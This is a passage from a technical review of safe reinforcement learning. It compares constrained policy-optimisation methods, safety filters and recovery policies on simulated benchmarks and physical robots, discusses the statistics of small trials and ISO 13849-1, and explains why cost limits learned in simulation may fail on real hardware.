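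The choice is easier on some other tasks. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 7.5 and a safety probability of 0.99. CPO was equally safe but had a safe reward of 0.96, while TRPO-Lagrangian reached 11 with a safety probability of 0.81. On Swimmer Velocity, P3O had about twice SB-TRPO's safe reward (94 against 48) but a lower safety probability (0.88 against 0.98).

Even a measured safety probability of 1 does not rule out rare accidents. Wagner and colleagues average over the last 50 episodes of each run, which gives about 250 episodes across five seeds. If all 250 are safe, the true rate of unsafe episodes could still be slightly over 1%.

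#### Problems with the safe reward

Safe reward counts the return of an unsafe episode as zero, which lowers a policy's score if its returns are positive but raises it if they are negative. For example, a robot with a return of −2 in every episode has a safe reward of −2 if all its episodes are safe and 0 if all are unsafe.

The safe reward is meaningful only together with the safety probability. On Swimmer Velocity, C-TRPO at a limit of zero had a safe reward of −18 and a safety probability of 0.97. TRPO-Lagrangian at a limit of 15 had a higher safe reward, 0, but only because none of its episodes were safe.

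Wagner and colleagues partly address this by highlighting the best safe reward among methods with a safety probability of at least 0.5, and the best safety probability among methods with a positive safe reward. But the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary and affects which version of SB-TRPO looks best. On Point Goal, a version with learned value functions had a safe reward of 5.0 and a safety probability of 0.51. It would easily beat the main version on the first criterion, although almost half its episodes were unsafe.

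#### Tuning and training time

The ten other algorithms used the default settings of a standard software library, except that the limit was set to zero. At this limit, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, so its starting value and learning rate matter more. Wagner and colleagues did not report searching for better values.

The researchers tried safety biases from 0.6 to 0.9 for SB-TRPO and used 0.75 on every task. Changing the bias mostly traded reward for safety along a nearly straight line, and the other methods they plotted usually fell below that line or had negative rewards. This makes it less likely that SB-TRPO's advantage came from a lucky choice of bias, but the researchers did not run a comparable search for the other algorithms.

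The ranking may also depend on when training stops. On Point Button, SB-TRPO kept improving in both reward and safety when Wagner and colleagues extended its training, while the other methods levelled off in the standard runs.

### Why C-TRPO does well in one paper and badly in the other

On Point Goal, C-TRPO's return was 20.9 in its own paper but −2.5 in the tests of SB-TRPO. Those tests used a cost limit of zero, which explains part of the difference because it restricts C-TRPO largely to recovery updates. Wagner and colleagues repeated some tests with a limit of 15.

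| Task | C-TRPO, limit 0: safe reward | Safety probability | C-TRPO, limit 15: safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.54 | 0.97 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Point Push | −1.4 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Point Goal | −2.2 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Swimmer Velocity | −18 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.009 |

On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO, which had a safe reward of 1.6 and a safety probability of 0.68. C-TRPO is therefore not generally weak on this task, despite its low reward at a limit of zero.

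Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the difficulty level. Scoring unsafe episodes as zero explains little of the gap, because C-TRPO's safe reward of 1.2 corresponds to a return of about 1.8 per safe episode, still less than a tenth of 20.9. At level 2, even CUP earned only 7.2, despite an average cost of 110. At level 1, all seven off-policy methods tested by Liu and colleagues earned more than 20 with a cost limit of 25. C-TRPO's own paper reports similar returns, which suggests that its tests also used level 1.

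On Car Circle, a positive limit raised C-TRPO's safe reward twentyfold and CPO's from 0.96 to 8.3, because it gives these two methods room to make ordinary updates. TRPO-Lagrangian's safe reward fell from 11 to 6.8. Wagner and colleagues conclude that a positive limit makes the methods less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving reward. On Car Circle, that is true of TRPO-Lagrangian but not of C-TRPO or CPO.

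The last row of the table also shows that an average limit of 15 permits very different distributions of violations across episodes. On Swimmer Velocity, nearly every episode contained a violation, as with Policy A in the first section. On Point Goal, two-thirds of the episodes had none, so the violations were concentrated in the remaining third, as with Policy B.

At a limit of zero, CPO had a safe reward of 880 on Hopper Velocity and C-TRPO only 4.2, although both were almost perfectly safe. This gap needs a different explanation, which may lie in how the methods update after a batch with no violations. CPO then counts the policy as feasible and can take an ordinary step towards higher return. C-TRPO's barrier becomes infinitely steep at zero slack, which may block such a step. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

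These experiments do not settle which method is better at a limit of 25. SB-TRPO cannot directly target a chosen positive limit, so Wagner and colleagues could not run it under C-TRPO's original conditions.

### Safety buffers and recovery policies

The large comparisons above test almost only constrained policy updates. Tests of safety buffers and recovery policies mostly use different tasks, measures and training algorithms.

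Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL on simple control problems, such as a pendulum, and on Safety Gym. They measured the cost of individual episodes, which Sauté RL is designed to limit and CPO is not. If Sauté RL has fewer high-cost episodes but a lower return, it has worked as designed, but this does not show that CPO has failed to do so.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in simulation, comparing methods by their ratio of task successes to constraint violations. Recovery RL had a higher ratio than the other methods they tested, but all of these methods trained off-policy, and none was a trust-region method such as CPO.

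The ratio also doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. A robot with 10 successes and 1 violation gets the same score as one with 1,000 successes and 100 violations, but if a violation destroys the robot, only the first is acceptable.

Recovery RL also starts with data on past violations, while CPO learns only from violations it causes during training. Counting only violations during training therefore favours Recovery RL, unless someone collected the prior data safely or the other algorithms receive the same data. The final controllers differ too, because only Recovery RL keeps a second policy running.

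Two software benchmarks include some of these approaches. Linrui Zhang and colleagues built *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) for simulated driving. It covers Recovery RL, off-policy Lagrangian training, a layer that corrects unsafe actions, and the team's own new penalty method. Because all of its algorithms learn off-policy, the difference in data use that complicates the comparison between SGPC and CPO does not affect its results. It does not include CPO or related trust-region methods.

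In *GUARD* (2023), Weiye Zhao and colleagues compared CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian training with methods that correct individual actions. They built the algorithms on TRPO and tested them on a wider range of robots than Safety Gym has. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the robot, so a result on the Point robot is weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform on a walking or flying one.

No recent study appears to compare constrained updates, safety buffers and recovery policies on equal terms. Such a study would need to test all three on the same robots with the same cost limits, prior data and number of steps, tune each method with the same effort, and count violations both during and after training.

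## Trials on physical robots

A policy that meets its cost limit in simulation may exceed it on a robot whose weight, friction or sensors differ from the simulated ones. Only hardware trials can measure the effect on cost, and the published trials are small. In most of them, researchers train a policy in simulation and run it on the robot without further training, so these trials provide no evidence about safe exploration. Of the trials below, only Recovery RL's involved learning on the robot.

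### Learning on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. Starting from either of two positions, the arm had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policy received only small colour images from an overhead camera. The researchers trained Recovery RL, ordinary SAC and a Lagrangian version of SAC three times each.

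Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. It also did best on a second task, in which the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. Three runs per method are too few to estimate the advantage precisely, and neither baseline was a trust-region method.

The violation counts leave out the offline data, in which 649 of the 6,000 transitions contained a violation. The Lagrangian method received the same data, so the comparison with Recovery RL is fair in this respect. The counts also depend on a neural network that inferred from the robot's readings whether the arm was touching something. Any contact the network missed would be absent from both the results and the training data.

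The safety critic missed the danger before every violation on this robot. The settings for this task, γ_risk = 0.55 and ε_risk = 0.05, suggest that the threshold was not the cause. With these settings, an accurate critic would trigger a hand-over up to five steps before a certain collision, since 0.55⁵ is just above 0.05, and even when the chance of collision on the next step was only 10%.

### PPO-EAL on simulated robots

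Ding and colleagues tested PPO-EAL in simulation before using it on hardware. They limited the fraction of time steps on which a quantity could exceed a threshold. For example, a simulated Franka arm had to reach randomly chosen poses and could exceed 90% of its permitted joint and end-effector speeds on at most 0.1% of steps. The table gives the values at the end of training.

| Method | Steps above the joint-speed threshold | Steps above the end-effector threshold | Reward |
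|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.47% | 2.8% | 18.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.041% | 0.055% | 18.8 |
| P3O | 0.003% | 0.008% | 33.4 |
| APPO | 0.057% | 0.092% | 33.4 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.090% | 0.11% | 35.4 |
| PPO-EAL with momentum | 0.085% | 0.088% | 34.1 |

PPO-EAL earned the most reward but slightly exceeded one limit, which the momentum version met. P3O earned only 2% less than the momentum version and exceeded the thresholds about 11 to 27 times less often. Ding and colleagues describe P3O as overly conservative, but many engineers would accept slightly less reward for far fewer violations. Plain PPO's low reward must be due to poor training, because adding a constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward.

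The second robot was a simulated ANYmal-C, a four-legged walking robot, which had to meet three limits at once. The thresholds for joint deviation, speed and torque were 0.5 rad, 6 rad/s and 75 Nm, which left a safety buffer below the physical limits of 0.6 rad, 8 rad/s and 80 Nm. The robot was allowed to exceed the three thresholds on up to 1%, 0.1% and 0.005% of steps respectively.

PPO-EAL and PPO-Lagrangian both met all three limits, with rewards of 27.6 and 27.2 respectively, but these figures come from a single random seed. When Ding and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds, PPO-EAL clearly failed on three and marginally exceeded a limit on the fourth. With momentum, two of the five seeds met every limit, one was marginal and two failed.

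The momentum version met all the limits on average over the five seeds, but a robot runs only one of the five policies. An engineer would have to test each trained policy and discard any that exceed a limit.

### Gear assembly on a real arm

For the hardware test, a robot arm had to place a gear on a shaft and turn it until it meshed with another gear. The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation, with a limit of 0.2% on the fraction of steps with a contact force above 15 N. To prepare it for the real arm, they added noise to the simulated position measurements and varied the controller's gains.

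In 20 hardware tests, PPO-EAL succeeded 80% of the time and plain PPO 30%. If each policy had 20 tests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56% to 94% and 12% to 54%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. With shaft positions outside the training range, PPO-EAL succeeded in about 80% of 20 runs, while PPO never succeeded.

| Successful trials only | PPO | PPO-EAL | PPO-EAL with momentum |
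|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak force | 53.4 N | 28.7 N | 21.5 N |
| Mean peak torque | 3.0 Nm | 3.0 Nm | 2.6 Nm |
| Mean completion time | 9.1 s | 11.3 s | 9.3 s |

PPO-EAL nearly halved the peak force, but its average peak was almost twice the 15 N threshold. The policy may still have met its limit, which allows forces above 15 N for 0.2% of the time, or about 0.02 seconds in an 11-second assembly. Ding and colleagues report how high the forces rose but not how long they stayed above 15 N, so the trial does not show whether the constraint held on the real arm.

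The force figures also exclude failed trials, which may have involved the hardest contacts, such as a gear jammed against the shaft. The PPO figures cover only about six assemblies.

A force limit may help the robot succeed at this particular task, since pressing too hard can jam the gear. Safety and success would then go together, unlike in tasks that reward speed. The hardware test also did not compare PPO-EAL with any other constrained method, so it is evidence that training with a force limit is better than training without one, but not that PPO-EAL is better than PPO-Lagrangian or P3O.

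### Quadrupeds

Work on legged robots has often used constraints to simplify reward design. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers for several legged robots of different shapes and tested them over difficult terrain, both in simulation and on real robots. Because they stated requirements as constraints, they had to tune only one reward coefficient. Their main claim is that constraints reduce engineering effort, not that they make accidents less likely.

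In a more recent trial, *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly compared constrained methods on a Unitree Go2 quadruped that played a game against a human. The attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the defender had to prevent this. The robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

S2C first trains a safety filter in simulation against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the game policy with PPO through this filter, which stays in place when the policy runs on the robot. The four baselines were trained in the same simulator but ran on the robot without a filter. One ended each training episode at the first violation, and another subtracted a fixed penalty for violations. Each method played ten rounds in each role.

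| Method | Attacking: rounds won | Attacking: rounds without a violation | Defending: rounds won | Defending: rounds without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

CPO committed a violation in every attacking round. It committed none as a defender, but only because it moved passively across the field and let the human through. Avoiding violations this way does not show that CPO is a useful controller, just as outscoring CPO in the simulated navigation tasks did not show that the stationary robots were useful.

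The gap between S2C and CPO in attack is too large to be chance, but the gap between S2C and early termination could be, because ten rounds are too few to distinguish a safety rate of 80% from one of 60%. S2C's learned filter also failed to prevent three violations in 20 rounds.

The human moved fastest against S2C, with a mean peak speed of 2.1 m/s when the robot attacked, compared with 1.3 m/s against CPO. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that S2C faced harder opposition. Another possible explanation is that the human had less time to reach a high speed against the less safe robots, because rounds ended at the first violation.

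The trial illustrates a general weakness of cost limits. The expected cost depends on both the policy and the opponent, so a policy that meets its limit against simulated opponents can exceed it against a person who plays differently. A robot working among people faces the same problem even if nobody is competing with it.

### Filters on humanoids and a robot arm

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a control barrier filter on a Unitree H1 humanoid. The robot's walking policy was trained in simulation with limits on joint positions, torques and ankle collisions. The training used Constraints as Terminations, a 2024 method that ends an episode with some probability when the robot violates a constraint, so that violations reduce its expected future reward.

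At each control step, the filter computes joint accelerations that satisfy all the limits while keeping the joint torques as close as possible to those the policy outputs. It also enforces joint speed limits that were not part of the policy's training. The researchers ran each version for about a minute on the robot and in simulation.

| Violations per second | Policy alone, simulation | Policy alone, robot | With filter, simulation | With filter, robot |
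|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0 | 0.80 |

Total violations fell by 92% on the robot, almost entirely because the torque violations disappeared. Clipping can also prevent excessive torque commands, but the hardware test did not include this simpler baseline. The filter reduced joint speed violations much less. A second version of the filter, which stays close to the policy's intended accelerations instead of its torques, had 1.32 speed violations per second, more than the policy alone. Each version was run only once, so either difference in speed violations could be due to chance.

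The same researchers tested the filter on a Kinova Gen3 arm, using a PPO policy trained without constraints. In ten cycles between two targets, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy. They then changed the policy's reference position so that the arm would move beyond a joint limit. The arm exceeded the limit and shut down without the filter, but stayed within all its limits when the filter was on.

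A humanoid can stay within its joint limits and still fall. In 200 simulated trials at an aggressive walking speed, the robot always violated a joint or collision limit when it ran the policy alone, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, it violated no limits but fell every time after about 3 seconds. If people are nearby, the fall may be more dangerous than violating a limit.

FAITH addresses this danger by treating a person's surroundings as the protected region and allowing the robot to fall elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained it in simulation for a 29-joint Unitree G1. When the robot only had to walk around protected regions, FAITH kept it out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated episodes, compared with 80.4% without a filter. When the robot was also pushed, the rates fell to 85.5% and 21.5%. A simpler barrier filter reached 84.5% in the push test, so most of the improvement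 there does not require FAITH's learned filter.

In the trials on the physical G1, boxes represented the person. The robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues call these demonstrations qualitative and report no safety rate for them. They also did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay, which could matter because the laser scanner updates only ten times a second, and a robot falling at 2 m/s moves 20 cm between scans.

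Before FAITH, *Agile But Safe* (2024) described a similar system, which used a learned estimate of danger to decide when a fast quadruped robot should switch to a recovery policy.

### What a small number of trials can establish

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a violation. If the probability of a violation in each trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n.

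| Trials without a violation | Violation probability still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

CPO's ten safe rounds as a defender are consistent with a true violation rate of one round in four. Even 100 safe rounds would be consistent with a rate of about one in 33.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Sixty seconds of walking contain dozens of similar steps, so hundreds of torque violations may have a single cause. Repeated tests of one policy do not show how much policies vary between training runs, and that variation mattered a great deal for PPO-EAL on the simulated quadruped. If researchers stop a trial whenever the robot looks unsafe, they may never observe the rare accidents that matter most.

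Small trials are more useful for finding problems and detecting large differences. One collision disproves a claim that collisions are impossible, and 20 gear assemblies were enough to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 30% one.

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines five performance levels by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The lowest level, a, requires a probability below 10⁻⁴, level d below 10⁻⁶, and the highest level, e, below 10⁻⁷.

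By the same statistical argument, demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour through testing alone would take about 30,000 hours without a failure, or more than three years of continuous operation. Demonstrating level d would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years. Twenty gear assemblies of 11 seconds each take less than four minutes, and even if none failed, the result would be compatible with a rate of 45 failures an hour.

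The standard's failure rates cover failures of a safety function, such as an emergency stop that does not respond, whereas the trials above count every step over a torque limit or every lost round. Engineers calculate the standard's rates from component reliability, redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, rather than by waiting for failures. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network that has learned to walk, so a trained policy's test record cannot by itself show that it meets one of the standard's levels.

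### Why a limit learned in simulation may not hold

Constrained training makes a policy sensitive to errors in the simulator. If exceeding the constraint limit would earn more reward, training pushes the policy right up to that limit, leaving no margin for a physical robot that behaves slightly differently from the simulated one.

Suppose a policy may exceed a joint-speed threshold on 0.1% of steps, and its joint speeds follow a normal distribution. Training to this limit puts the mean speed 3.1 standard deviations below the threshold. If the physical robot's joints move half a standard deviation faster on average, the robot exceeds the threshold on about 0.5% of steps, five times the limit. A shift of one standard deviation raises the rate to 1.8%.

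The same argument that bounds the effect of a policy change also bounds the effect of a wrong simulator. If the simulator's and the robot's next-state distributions have a total variation of at most ε_m in every state, and each step costs at most 1, then

| J_C,robot − J_C,sim | ≤ γ·ε_m/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99, an ε_m of 0.001 allows an error of 9.9, about four times a discounted limit of 2.5. The bound is even less informative for most robots because their motion is nearly deterministic. If the simulator puts a foot one millimetre from its real position, the simulated and real distributions barely overlap and ε_m is close to 1.

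Muraccioli and colleagues found that the mass of a real Unitree H1 robot differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. They partly corrected the model before training, yet the policy still broke its torque limits almost three times as often on the robot as in simulation.

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulated robot's properties during training, makes a policy less dependent on one set of values. It does not ensure that a particular robot stays within the limit, because the constraint usually applies to the average over all the simulated versions. For example, a policy might exceed a threshold on 0.2% of steps with a heavy robot and never with a light one. If both are equally common in training, the average is 0.1%, which meets a limit of 0.1%, but a heavy real robot would exceed that limit for as long as it used the policy.

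Learning has stopped by deployment and the multiplier no longer changes, so nothing corrects the error after that. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides only soft constraints and depends heavily on an accurate simulation, and they plan to add a safety shield.

A runtime filter can respond to what the robot is doing. Muraccioli and colleagues add that an engineer can change a filter's limits without retraining the policy, for example when the robot moves to a more crowded workspace. Their filter also estimates unexpected forces from the robot's motion and compensates for them.

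The filter still depends on its model. If the actual joint acceleration differs from the planned one by at most δ̄, the joint speed can exceed its limit by up to δ̄/λ, where λ sets how quickly the filter lets the speed approach the limit. An error of 5 rad/s² with λ = 10 per second allows an excess of 0.5 rad/s. When a foot hits the ground, the forces change faster than the filter can estimate them, which probably explains some of the remaining speed violations on the H1. On rough simulated terrain, the limits sometimes conflicted, so the filter had no solution.

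Adding a filter only after training can also disrupt the task. Wu and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding S2C's filter to the trained baseline policies in the attack-and-defence game.

| Method | Rounds without a violation: before and after adding the filter | Rounds won: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 47% → 71% | 22% → 31% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 68% → 76% | 63% → 50% |
| Early termination | 70% → 69% | 68% → 46% |
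| S2C, trained with the filter | 88% | 78% |

The filter made CPO safer and more successful, but PPO-Lagrangian and early termination both lost more rounds with it, and early termination became no safer. Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to policies that keep outputting actions the filter has to override. The Kinova arm had no such loss because its normal movements stayed well within the limits, so the filter rarely intervened.
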